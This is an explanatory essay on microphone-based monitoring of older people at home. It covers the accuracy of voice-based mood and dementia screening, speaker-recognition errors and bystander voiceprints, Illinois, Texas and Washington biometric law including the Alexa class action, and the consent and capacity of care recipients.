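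For depression, clinicians can at least provide a reference diagnosis. Kintsugi, an American company, told regulators that its model could detect signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech, and that it had tested the model against a structured interview by a clinician. Such an interview is a better standard than a listener's opinion of a clip. The company closed in February 2026 and released its models for others to use. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, its founder, Chang, blamed timing and a distressed market, so the closure is not evidence that the method failed.

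The evidence is strongest for cognitive decline. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* concludes that speech analysis distinguishes well between people with mild impairment and unimpaired people, and finds no sign that unfavourable studies went unpublished. It also calls for validation in more diverse populations.

The neurologist Ihab Hajjar has a more practical complaint. Models, he has remarked, flag 60 to 70% of patients as impaired when only 10 to 15% are. Take 100 patients, of whom 12 are impaired, and a model that flags 65. In the best case it catches all 12, and the share of flags that are right is

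12 ÷ 65 ≈ 18%.

The other 53 flags are false alarms. A person picked at random has a 12% chance of being impaired. For a flagged person, the chance is at most 18%, and it is lower if the model misses anyone who is impaired.

Lima and colleagues measured error rates for a model trained to detect dementia from the language people used to describe a picture. When they tested it on 22 residents of retirement homes, its sensitivity, the share of impaired people it flags, stayed at about 70%. Its specificity, the share of unimpaired people it does not flag, fell from 83.3% on the main test set to 52.5%. Applying those rates to the same imaginary 100 patients gives the following results.

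| Error rates from | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajjar's remark, best case | 65 | 12 | 18% |
| Lima and colleagues, main test set | 23 | 8 | 36% |
| Lima and colleagues, retirement homes | 50 | 8 | 17% |

The retirement home figures are close to Hajjar's, but only eight of the 22 residents were unimpaired, so the true specificity could be well above or below 52.5%. The trial was also harder than the main test because the impaired residents had no dementia diagnosis and some participants spoke Spanish, which the researchers translated. On the main test set, the researchers reduced false alarms by sorting people into low, medium and high risk and making no prediction for the medium-risk group, which improved specificity by 13%.

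Lima and colleagues also found software unreliable at separating the participant's voice from the interviewer's, and analysed the two together. This barely changed the language measures in a picture test, but at home a talkative visitor could contribute most of the words.

A screening test with many false alarms can still be worthwhile if a clinician follows up each flag with a better test, but a score shown on a relative's phone comes without that follow-up.

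### What American regulators have reviewed

In the United States, the regulatory status of a health claim depends largely on what the company says its product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) divides mental health software into three groups. Some software is not a medical device, and some performs low-risk functions that the agency could regulate but chooses not to. The rest needs review before sale, and a new type of diagnostic device may have to go through a route called De Novo.

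A product that claims to diagnose depression from a voice would belong in the last group. Kintsugi was preparing a De Novo submission in November 2025, three months before the company closed, and Chang did not say in the farewell that the FDA had granted it. JubileeTV calls its scores "non-diagnostic", and Wright mentions no FDA authorisation. Sensi's FAQ cites the American health privacy law HIPAA and the information security standard ISO 27001, but neither covers the accuracy of mood labels.

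Speakers at the FDA's meeting disagreed about whether the boundary makes sense. Diana Zuckerman, head of a health research centre, argued that wellness tools and mental health devices overlap, and that a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at a wellness app company, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk tools. The meeting was about generative AI, but the dispute applies equally to voice scores. A family may treat a falling "cognitive patterns" score as a warning of dementia, regardless of any disclaimer.

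### What a label reveals, and what a wrong one does

People can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices. A man who tells his daughter on the phone that he is fine has decided what to disclose. Software that labels his tone as depressed discloses something he withheld, possibly without his knowledge. In Nissenbaum's terms, the type of information has changed, because a chat about the weather now yields information about his health. Deleting the recording does not remove that information if the label is kept. Some software can disguise the emotion in a voice before the audio leaves a device.

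A wrong label can also do harm. A false "low mood" might lead to an unnecessary doctor's appointment or strengthen a family's case for a nursing home. A false "neutral" could reassure a relative who would otherwise have called. A mistaken cognitive score could make relatives less willing to believe a person with suspected dementia, including when that person objects to the monitor.

Care workers face a different risk, which is that software could mistake a loud voice for anger when a worker has to shout to a client who is hard of hearing. Sensi says that its product is not meant to grade care workers, but also that it can help agencies recognise those who do well. If an agency gives praise or better shifts based on such labels, a worker whose voice is misread loses out even without receiving a bad grade. The worker would need the recording to challenge the label, so deleting audio quickly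 protects privacy but also removes the evidence. European law restricts emotion recognition at work.

Public microphones have already prompted a similar argument. Flock Safety, which sells gunshot detectors to American cities, began a pilot to detect "human distress" with them, and at first advertised that they would listen for screaming. Guariglia (2026) reports in *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout Of Audio "Distress Detection" Of Human Voices* that the company dropped the feature in July 2026 after what it called "careful consideration and community consultation". Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had campaigned against it, partly because a false alarm could send armed police to a loud conversation. A false alarm from a home monitor usually leads to a phone call instead, but a family or an agency decides whether to install the monitor, without public consultation.

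## Speaker registration and the voices it leaves out

A mood score or a recorded cough is of little use unless the software attaches it to the right person. Registering a voice lets the device label that person's later speech with their name. The voices of people who never registered are harder for the software to handle.

### From a voice sample to a name

*HyVox* (2026) describes a speaker recogniser that runs on a low-power chip. A new user speaks for 60 seconds. The device cuts the sample into 29 overlapping three-second pieces, and a neural network turns each piece into a list of 32 numbers. The device averages the 29 lists into a 64-byte voiceprint and stores it under the person's name. To remove a person, the device deletes that entry.

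The network was trained on thousands of other speakers and does not change when someone registers. If the manufacturer replaces it, the old voiceprints stop working, because the new network produces different numbers for the same voice. *HyVox* has everyone register again. A company could instead make new voiceprints from the original samples, which gives it a reason to keep raw audio.

When someone speaks later, the device computes a list of numbers from the new speech and compares it with each stored voiceprint. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, it is

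cos(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²)).

The score is 1 when the two lists have the same pattern and falls towards −1 as they diverge. Suppose voiceprints had only two numbers and a resident's was (0.6, 0.8). New speech producing (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against it, and speech producing (1, 0) would score 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the device would accept the first as the resident and reject the second. If several people have registered, the device finds the person with the highest score and labels the speech with their name if that score reaches the threshold, or "unknown" if it doesn't.

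*Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) defines two error rates that depend on the threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as a match. The false rejection rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it rejects. A higher threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

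A product can use a different threshold. A bank that lets customers into their accounts by voice would set it high to keep impostors out. The maker of a care monitor might set it low to avoid missing the care recipient's speech, and the device would then label more of her visitors' speech as hers.

### How often the match is wrong

One recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard test made from YouTube clips. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems in less favourable conditions. The table gives average equal error rates for two collections of short clips and two of overlapping speech.

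| Speech | Easier collection | Harder collection |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second long | 31.2% | 36.1% |
| Three seconds long | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| Light overlap between speakers | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| Heavy overlap between speakers | 17.6% | 30.0% |

The harder overlap figures come from recordings of dinner parties in people's homes, which are probably closer to what a care monitor picks up. Speech recorded at a distance was among the conditions with average error rates of about 15% to 18%. A few weak systems raise all these averages, but even the best of the 18 systems had an error rate of about 10% across all the conditions tested.

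A remark such as "I took it" lasts about a second. The method in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) is designed for short speech but still has an error rate of 8.3% on one-second clips. *HyVox* makes its first decision after nine seconds of sound, which improves accuracy, but nine seconds of a lively conversation may include two or three speakers.

Young children are much harder to recognise than adults. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification* that a system trained on adults had an error rate of 0.80% on adults and 30.65% on kindergarten pupils. Further training on children's speech reduced the pupils' rate to 8.90% but raised the adults' to 7.01%. A combined system, which first estimates whether the speaker is a child, had error rates of 8.90% on kindergarten pupils and 1.89% on adults.

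Children's voices also change as they grow. Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, reduced errors by 19.4% when a child's two voice samples were recorded a year apart, but by only 6.1% when they were three years apart. A grandchild who registers at six will probably have to register again when older.

The evidence is less clear for older adults. *InterBias-SV* (2026) gives average error rates of 11.1% for young speakers, 13.4% for middle-aged speakers and 13.0% for older speakers. These gaps are much smaller than the differences among the 12 systems tested. *SeniorTalk* (2025) reports error rates of 10.24% to 19.26% for Mandarin speakers aged 75 and over, even after the systems had trained on similar speech. It has no younger group for comparison, so age may not be the cause. *VoxAging* (2025) found that accuracy declines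 as speakers age after registering, which matters for a monitor that stays in a home for years. Illness may matter more than age, as Potamitis's system missed the couple with dementia more often than anyone else.

### Analysing a voice to find out that it is a stranger's

A device usually has to analyse a voice to tell that the speaker hasn't registered. It computes a voiceprint, which is a list of numbers, from the visitor's speech and compares it with every stored voiceprint before returning "unknown". It has therefore made a voiceprint of someone who never agreed to one. A device that identifies nobody avoids this, but it can't exclude visitors from monitoring. A microphone that picks up only its wearer avoids it by not capturing visitors' speech.

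Designers can fairly reply that a voiceprint does little harm if the device erases it within seconds and never sends it anywhere, but some ways of improving accuracy involve analysing strangers for longer. The system in *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) pools stretches of speech that seem to come from one person, because a longer sample produces a better voiceprint. It does this before it checks whether the person has registered, so a talkative visitor gets a more accurate voiceprint than a quiet one. Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition*, tested "passive enrollment", in which software builds profiles from recordings that nobody has labelled with names. A monitor that did this could create a lasting profile of a friend who came every Tuesday, even if the friend had done nothing to register.

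Once the device has labelled a voice "unknown", discarding the audio best protects the speaker's privacy. *WSCoach* (2025), a research wearable that alerts its wearer to unwanted words in their speech, discards all raw audio immediately after processing. The paper still acknowledges that bystanders may not have consented to the processing, and proposes that later versions isolate the wearer's voice. In a care monitor, discarding audio can also put the care recipient at risk. If the device wrongly rejects 5% of her remarks and she makes 400 in a day, it discards 20 of them. Cries for help may be disproportionately common among those 20, because a frightened voice can sound unlike the calm sample she gave at registration. The designer could exempt screams from the check, but the device would then also save a visitor's scream.

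Keeping the audio under the label "unknown speaker" avoids that loss but does little to protect the visitor. If the client says "Thanks, Maria" just before the unknown speaker replies, anyone reading the transcript can identify her. An agency can identify its own care workers even more easily, because it knows who was on shift.

Masking is a compromise in which software mutes or distorts the stranger's part of a recording. It works poorly when people talk over one another, which is also when recognition is least accurate. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) tries a softer form that leaves every word in the recording but trains two audio models to refuse questions about a bystander. The training set had 3,768 mixed recordings and 75,000 questions, half of them about bystanders. The models learned to refuse when instructed to and to answer otherwise, so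 a bystander's privacy depends on whoever writes the instructions.

The device could instead ask visitors for consent, which is the only one of these responses that gives them a say. But unless it asks at every visit, it has to store a voiceprint to match each visitor to their earlier answer, even if they refused.

### Twelve remarks under the wrong name

Suppose that three residents have registered and that the false acceptance rate is 2% for each of them. A visitor makes 200 remarks in an afternoon. If the three comparisons go wrong independently of one another, the chance that at least one resident's voiceprint matches a given remark is

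1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059.

At an error rate of 5.9%, the device files about 12 of the visitor's 200 remarks under a resident's name. If one of them is "I've stopped taking my pills", the agency may call about the wrong person.

Independence here means that a remark resembling one resident's voice is no more likely than any other remark to resemble another resident's. This is probably not exactly true, but the effect on the total is limited. It would be 4 if the same remarks matched all three residents, and 12 if no remark matched more than one. The 2% is a weaker assumption because it is an average over many strangers. A daughter who sounds like her mother could have dozens of remarks misfiled, while a grandson could have none.

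Registering more people makes the monitor more likely to mistake a stranger for one of them, because the stranger's voice has more voiceprints to resemble. *HyVox* tested this in simulated households made from recordings of people reading aloud. The equal error rate for telling guests from members was 5.5% with two people registered and 13.2% with 20. At the threshold that suited two people, the system would have accepted 32.1% of guest speech as a member's in a household of 20, so *HyVox* raises the threshold as more people register. If an agency registered all its care workers so that the monitor could recognise them, the monitor would more often mistake the client's friends for registered people or fail to recognise the registered people themselves. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) reduced errors by 28% to 39% by adapting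 the comparison to each household.

### What became of consent mode

Limitless, an American start-up, sold a wearable microphone called the Pendant that recorded and summarised its owner's conversations. In 2024 it promoted a "consent mode". ZDNET, citing The Verge, reported that in this mode the Pendant would detect a new voice and record it only after the person had agreed. Press reports said that the mode was off by default. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, called this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" in a comment reproduced in the university's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You* (2024).

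It is unclear whether consent mode ever reached customers. Limitless' undated page *Feature Ideas* lists it among suggestions such as filtering out the television. The Limitless help centre's index includes an article on how to ask for consent but none on consent mode.

In *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*, Liou made the wearer of the Pendant responsible for consent. Owners were told to explain the device before switching it on, to stop if anyone objected, and to delete anything recorded without permission if they could not get permission afterwards. Liou said the device's white light was not enough notice by itself and told owners not to leave the Pendant recording all the time. A care monitor, however, has to listen all the time, and often nobody in the room is responsible for explaining it to a visitor.

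Liou's companion page, *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, addressed people who talk to a wearer. It explained that the app might recognise speakers across recordings, that Limitless might use the information to train AI, and that how long it kept a recording depended mainly on the pendant's owner. The page advised anyone worried about a recording to contact the person who made it.

*Meta acquires AI wearables start-up Limitless* (Rogerson, 2025) reports that Meta bought Limitless in December 2025 and the Pendant went off sale. Owners had to accept new privacy terms or export and delete their data, according to TechInformed's *Meta acquires Limitless, Pendant users moved to free unlimited plan*. The owners made this choice, although the recordings also contained other people's voices.

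### The Illinois law and the Alexa case

In the United States, the laws on voiceprints are mostly state laws and are separate from those on recording conversations. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 counts a voiceprint as a biometric identifier, along with fingerprints and face scans. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person that it is doing so, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. The act also prohibits profiting from biometric data and restricts its disclosure.

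People can sue under the act without waiting for a regulator. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method.

The main voice assistant case under BIPA concerns Amazon's Alexa, whose Voice ID feature has users read set phrases aloud so that it can recognise their voices. Bennett Wilcosky, Michael Gunderson and Gunderson's three-year-old child sued in 2019. Biometric Update's *Amazon hit by Illinois biometric data privacy suit for Alexa recordings* reports that they proposed separate classes for registered users, non-users and minors. In February 2021 the judge sent voiceprint claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *Wilcosky v. Amazon.Com, Inc. et al*. The order, which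 Docket Alarm (2021) reproduces, treated the child's claim separately and allowed Amazon to renew its motion to dismiss that claim.

A later version of the complaint added Julia Bloom Stebbins, who had never registered. She alleged that she had spoken near Jason Stebbins's Alexa device, and that Alexa had made a voiceprint of her to check whether her voice matched his. Amazon replied that she was a "total stranger" it had no way to identify. The court let her claim go ahead in November 2023, as Maatman and Zmick explain in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. BIPA does not require any relationship between the company and the person, and the judge declined to add that requirement.

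The registered users' claims survived too, though the judge considered it "a close call". Amazon had told them that Alexa would learn their voices, but not specifically that it was collecting a voiceprint, which is a biometric identifier.

The ruling is important for care monitors because Bloom Stebbins objected to the check itself. If her reading of the law is right, a company in Illinois would need a visitor's written release before its device could detect that the visitor was a stranger. But the judge decided only that the complaint was strong enough to proceed, so Amazon could still show that it made no voiceprint of her, or that a brief comparison does not count as collecting one.

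In November 2025 the same judge allowed the case to continue as a class action. Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025) describes the class as Illinois residents for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Duane Morris puts the class at about 1.18 million people, so damages could reach $1.2 billion at the lower rate and $5.9 billion at the higher one. That count covers only people who registered for Voice ID. The class definition might also fit a visitor like Bloom Stebbins, but the judge relied on class members having all seen the same registration screens, which a visitor would not have seen. A visitor would also struggle to prove that Amazon had made a voiceprint it never linked to a name.

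Whether Voice ID creates a "voiceprint" is still disputed, and Duane Morris's lawyers expected Amazon to argue that it does not. Loevy's newer *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) alleges that Amazon uses the word in its documentation for two other voice products. Amazon's cloud business faces a separate suit over voice biometrics in an Illinois state court. A federal judge in Delaware refused to block that suit, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon can’t block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed*.

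A care agency would have a defence that Amazon lacks. BIPA excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court applied the second exclusion to nurses who had to scan their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets. An agency could try to use that exclusion for care workers as well as clients, though much home care is not medical and may fall outside it. The exclusion is hardest to apply to a visiting friend, who is neither a patient nor a worker.

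### Texas and Washington

Texas prohibits companies from capturing a voiceprint for a commercial purpose unless they first inform the person and get consent, which doesn't have to be in writing. They must generally destroy the voiceprint within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a visitor can file a complaint but can't sue.

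Washington, where Blum's father lives, has two relevant statutes. The first, from 2017, regulates "enrolling" people, which means storing a template in a database that matches it to a specific individual, so a device that computes a visitor's voiceprint and then erases it has not enrolled the visitor. The statute also excludes data generated from audio recordings, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

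The My Health My Data Act of 2023 is broader because it covers voice recordings from which a company could extract an identifying template, even if it has not extracted one. It also allows individuals to sue, but it does not protect people acting in an employment context. A friend visiting the father's Seattle home might therefore have a claim over a recording even though the paid care worker in the same conversation does not.

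## Consent of the person receiving care

For consent to be valid, a person must have relevant information about the device, understand it, be free to refuse and be able to withdraw later. A signature on the written release that Illinois requires for a voiceprint does not prove that these conditions were met.

Crowther and McGregor (2022), in *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage*, apply a similar standard to technology in social care. They write that older people need accessible information about what a device does and all its risks. They also say that care providers must offer an alternative without the technology, and that people who change their minds must not get worse care as a result.

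The emergency pendant met much of this standard without paperwork, because its wearer chose when to call for help. In KUOW's *What are the privacy risks of assistive tech for older adults*, Clara Berridge, a gerontologist at the University of Washington, describes a shift about a decade ago from buttons that people press to "more passive systems". With a passive system, consent given at installation has to cover all later monitoring.

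To give informed consent to a pod that listens all day, the care recipient would need to know which sounds and topics trigger a recording, who receives it, what the software infers from a voice and how often it misses a fall. Sensi's accuracy figure does not cover falls, so relatives cannot use it to explain how much safety the person would gain by giving up privacy. No one can list in advance what a microphone will pick up, because that depends on what people say.

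### What older people understand

Relatives may assume that an older parent could not follow an explanation of the monitoring. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) tested that assumption in interviews with 18 women who received food from Meals on Wheels, a meal delivery service, and 10 of the women's adult children. The women lived alone, had several chronic conditions and were 77 years old on average. After the interviewer described a location tracker, activity sensors and a web camera, participants explained in their own words what each device collected, who received the information and how.

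Every woman could do this, although all ten children had said that their mothers would not understand. Seven did not think it important that their mothers understood fully. One daughter said "the less, the better" about a camera, because details would make it seem "too imposing".

These results may not hold for people with dementia, because Meals on Wheels invited only clients who showed no sign of cognitive decline. The participants were also mostly white, had not used the devices and did not discuss an audio monitor.

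Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, interviewed four women and one man, aged 62 to 85, who lived alone in New York City and had each used an Amazon Echo Show, an Alexa speaker with a screen, for at least five weeks. The researchers based a set of cards on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Each card named a recipient, a type of data or a condition, and the researchers tailored some cards to the participant's use of the speaker. Participants judged, for example, whether it was appropriate for their doctor to receive the questions they had asked Alexa. They then reconsidered as the interviewer added conditions, such as the information being sold to others.

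The five participants thought of Amazon's employees as warehouse staff and delivery drivers, and none connected them with the people who build and monitor Alexa. One woman was confident that Amazon would know what she bought but could not hear her at home. All five were unsure how the device worked behind the scenes. Cuadra and colleagues conclude that the participants did not understand enough to give proper consent.

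The cards also brought out objections that general questions had missed. A woman of 85 began by saying that she did not care who knew what she said or did, then objected to her doctor learning what time she had answered a health questionnaire. All five participants were happy for the doctor to have their answers, but none would have sent them to an Amazon employee. If a family asks only "Are you comfortable with this?", the person may therefore agree to something they would refuse if asked more specific questions. But specific questions are tiring. One participant called the session "worse than going to school", even though it covered only a small part of what the speaker can share.

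A study of five people cannot show how common such gaps are, and without a younger group for comparison it cannot show that age causes them. The interviews also took place by phone or video call during the Covid pandemic.

The two studies are compatible because Berridge and Wetle asked about a device's basic function just after explaining it, while Cuadra and colleagues asked about the companies behind a device that people had used for weeks. Many older adults can probably understand that a pod listens and alerts an agency. They would need more help understanding voiceprints and mood scores, as would many of the sons and daughters who install the pods.

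### When refusing may mean moving out

Nine of the ten adult children in Berridge and Wetle's study were confident they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring. One said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." The mothers were less willing than their children to consider each device, now or in the future.

| Device | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracker | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
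| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Three of the children were already considering a camera and said it would not affect privacy, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

In *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026), family caregivers also wanted an assistant that would persuade older adults to accept help, and this was among their top priorities. One imagined the actor Harrison Ford reassuring people about wearing adult diapers. The study involved six caregivers and three older adults, aged 75 to 85, and each group attended its own series of four workshops between January and April 2024. Participants discussed their experience of care, invented future voice assistants through sketches and role play, and then criticised their own ideas on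 ethical grounds.

The older adults prioritized quick information and emotional support. One wanted a "kill switch" for an assistant that went too far. Another found a small device like Alexa acceptable partly because it could hear but not see. The sample was very small, and everyone in it already used voice assistants or was interested in them. Four of the six caregivers also counted themselves as older adults, so the study allows only a rough comparison of the two groups. The assistants were imaginary, so the study cannot show how people would behave with a real one.

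Persuasion can be legitimate, since a daughter may have good reasons that her mother comes to share. The pressure is greater when the family presents a care home as the only alternative to monitoring, as Blum's father may have believed it was. Berridge's work suggests two reasons why such consent is ethically weak.

A person may agree to audio monitoring without having had a real choice. Someone offered only a microphone or a care home may choose the microphone even if they don't find being recorded acceptable. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning tool that offers alternatives to each device so that using it is "a true choice".

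Monitoring can also undermine the independence that people accept it to keep, if it makes them act at home as they would in an institution. Berridge and Wetle reject the common idea that older adults simply trade privacy for independence, because the women they interviewed saw the two as connected. One said she would be afraid to take forbidden food from the refrigerator on camera. Most had some concern that monitoring could invade the privacy of romantic relationships.

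Consent can still be valid when the choice is hard, as when a patient accepts surgery because the alternative is death. But that patient's surgeon has no gentler cure to offer, while a family may be able to offer a pendant, a radar sensor or more visits. If relatives hide those options, the consent is invalid because it is uninformed. If none of the options would work or the family cannot afford them, the choice is harsh, but the care recipient may still be making it freely. The surgeon also did not cause the illness, whereas a son who threatens to arrange a move unless his father accepts the microphone controls the penalty for refusing.

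### The right to accept, and the dignity of risk

Defenders of monitoring can also appeal to autonomy. Adults often give up privacy for something they value more, for example by taking in a lodger to help with the rent. A well-informed woman who fears lying on the floor after a fall more than being overheard is entitled to accept a monitor. Refusing it on her behalf, on the grounds that someone so dependent on others cannot truly agree, overrides her judgement just as installing one without asking her would. A rule that nobody in her position can consent would also leave the most dependent people with fewer options than anyone else.

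The person receiving care may have a lot to lose by refusing monitoring. Ho (2020) points out that if she can no longer live at home, institutional care may be unavailable or unaffordable. Sensi's *Care Unfiltered* argues that a single fall "can end someone's independence forever". This danger is real, though the company has an interest in stressing it.

In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report a June 2020 online survey of 825 American adults, 60% of whom were 65 or older. Of all respondents, 57.9% were somewhat or very comfortable with their main support person recording audio at home to detect changes in brain health, and 71.1% were comfortable with location tracking while driving. Women were less comfortable than men with audio recording. The figures may not represent older Americans, because 96% of the sample was white and about three-quarters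 had a college degree. The audio question was also about one trusted supporter, so the result probably overstates comfort with recordings that go to an agency.

Critics of monitoring often invoke the "dignity of risk", the idea that ordinary risks are part of a dignified adult life and that protecting someone from all of them can be demeaning. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, introduced the phrase in 1972. Blum's friend expressed the same idea by claiming a right to fall down. A daughter in Berridge and Wetle's study said that "everyone has the right to fail", though she found the decision about monitoring confusing.

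The principle protects a person's freedom to choose among risks, including the loss of privacy, so it allows her to choose a monitor. A monitor might even let her take a bigger risk, such as living alone after a bad fall. The principle counts against relatives who use the monitor to forbid small risks, for example by phoning to object whenever a transcript mentions a stepladder.

### Whether monitoring makes people safer

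Giving up privacy for safety makes sense only if the monitor provides some safety. An alert cannot prevent the fall that triggers it, so the most direct benefit would be less time on the floor. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without a monitor, counting their hours on the floor, injuries and moves into care homes. Studies of attitudes and understanding do not measure these outcomes. Congdon says the Canadian monitoring system has the "potential" to support safer ageing at home, which is a weaker claim than saying it has done so. An undated guide from the engineering association IEEE says that remote monitoring reduces hospital readmissions when clinicians follow up promptly, but it identifies no particular study, and the claim is not about microphones or falls.

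In interviews for *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities*, older Swedes said that monitoring could make them feel safer because staff could respond quickly, but that it could also feel intrusive. The interviewees lived in housing with staff to call on, which most people living at home do not have.

Monitoring can also change how relatives behave. The survey paper by Berridge and colleagues cites an ethnography (a study based on close observation) of people with dementia and their caregivers. Caregivers who used sensors and fall detectors restricted the movement of the people they cared for, removed their privileges and visited them less. The finding does not show how common this is, but a monitor that replaces visits could leave someone lonelier without making them safer.

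Berridge (2017), in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, interviewed older people in low-income housing that had a monitoring system. Some adopted it, others declined or stopped using it, and some found creative ways to "misuse" it. In another study, which Berridge and Wetle cite, 60% of people with home monitoring were concerned about privacy or information security, and these concerns grew over a year of use. Early agreement therefore doesn't reliably predict what someone will want later.

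### Forgetting and changing one's mind

In the survey of 825 adults, 94% said that being able to pause a device for privacy was very or extremely important. Smaller majorities gave the same rating to a trial period before deciding to keep the device (84%) and reminders of what it collects (76%), and 67% wanted their support person to check whether they had changed their mind. Berridge and colleagues note that such controls are not standard in technology for elder care.

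A pause button helps only a person who remembers that the device is there. An Alexa speaker lights up when it responds to its wake word, but a monitor that listens continuously has no such moment to signal, and people soon stop noticing a light that is always on. A care recipient could unplug the pod, but if someone else holds the account, that person can plug it back in.

Attachment to a device can make it harder to switch off. One woman in Cuadra and colleagues' study relied on her speaker for company and was afraid to unplug it in case it never worked again. A care recipient who believes that a pod keeps her alive may also be afraid to unplug it.

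Dementia makes consent harder, because a person may agree to monitoring and then forget both the agreement and the reason for it. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a review, quotes a warning that people who forget why they are being monitored may become anxious about being watched and disable or destroy the equipment. Reminders might reassure one person but upset another every time. The family can avoid the upset by no longer mentioning the device, but the person with dementia would then see the listening as secret.

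Repeated consent would require a conversation as well as an on-screen prompt. Once a month, at a time when the care recipient is usually alert, a relative could show her the device, play a recent clip and tell her who had received it. The relative could then ask whether she consents to monitoring in particular rooms and at particular hours. IEEE recommends separate switches, so a person could accept activity monitoring at night and refuse audio during the day.

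IEEE also describes software that gives a brief cognitive check and passes the decision to a chosen representative if the result is poor. Someone could lose her say because she did badly on the check one morning. A general score is also a poor test of whether she understands this particular decision.

### Who decides when capacity is lost

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made, so someone who can no longer manage her investments may still be able to refuse a microphone in her bedroom. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, a plan for a trial in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan, notes that a diagnosis of dementia does not by itself remove capacity. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision.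 Retaining it only briefly can be enough, so a woman who agreed to a monitoring device on Tuesday may have given valid consent even if she has forgotten it by Thursday. An unwise choice does not prove a lack of capacity.

When the person receiving care cannot decide whether to be recorded, her daughter or whoever pays the bill does not automatically have general legal authority to decide for her. She may have signed a power of attorney while she had capacity, naming someone to act for her. A power over money would usually let that person pay for a monitoring service, but it does not settle whether they may decide that she should be recorded. A power over health or personal care is a better fit, and generally takes effect only when she cannot decide for herself. If no document covers the matter, a court can appoint a guardian, whose authority depends on the court's order and local law.

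American rules differ by state, and documents written before these devices existed are unlikely to mention a microphone. Someone with authority over personal care could plausibly approve one as part of that care. They would normally have to consider the care recipient's known wishes and interests, and the English act also requires them to consider less restrictive options. None of these powers lets a representative consent for a visiting friend.

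A time limit would make a guardian's decision to allow monitoring easier to justify. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* suggests that video monitoring of a patient might be acceptable for a short time in specific circumstances, such as a risk of self-harm. A guardian could likewise approve a microphone for two weeks after a hospital stay and then review whether the person receiving care still needs it.

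Representatives often misjudge what the person would want. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers, in which caregivers consistently underestimated how much the person cared about autonomy, control and safety, among other values. Crowther and McGregor argue that people whom others consider incapable should get help making decisions instead of having others decide for them. That is a good rule while a person can express a preference, but someone else still has to choose for a person who cannot.

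The reactions of a person who cannot give full consent still matter. Researchers call such a person's agreement, whether in words or behaviour, assent. *Delirium superimposed on dementia in nursing homes*, a study plan, requires written consent from each resident's legal representative. Staff must still stop an assessment if the resident seems unwilling, and immediately remove a movement sensor if it causes distress. In *Using a Transdisciplinary Approach in Learning Communities for Designing Wearable Stress Management*, a professional caregiver who knew each wearer well watched for resistance, which the researchers would have treated as withdrawal.

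This approach is harder to apply to a microphone. A person can tug at a sensor on her skin, but a silent pod gives her nothing to react to, so her calm does not show that she accepts it. Someone would have to show her the pod, explain it and watch her response. Ethics committees also reviewed the research projects' plans, but a family buying a monitor has no such review.

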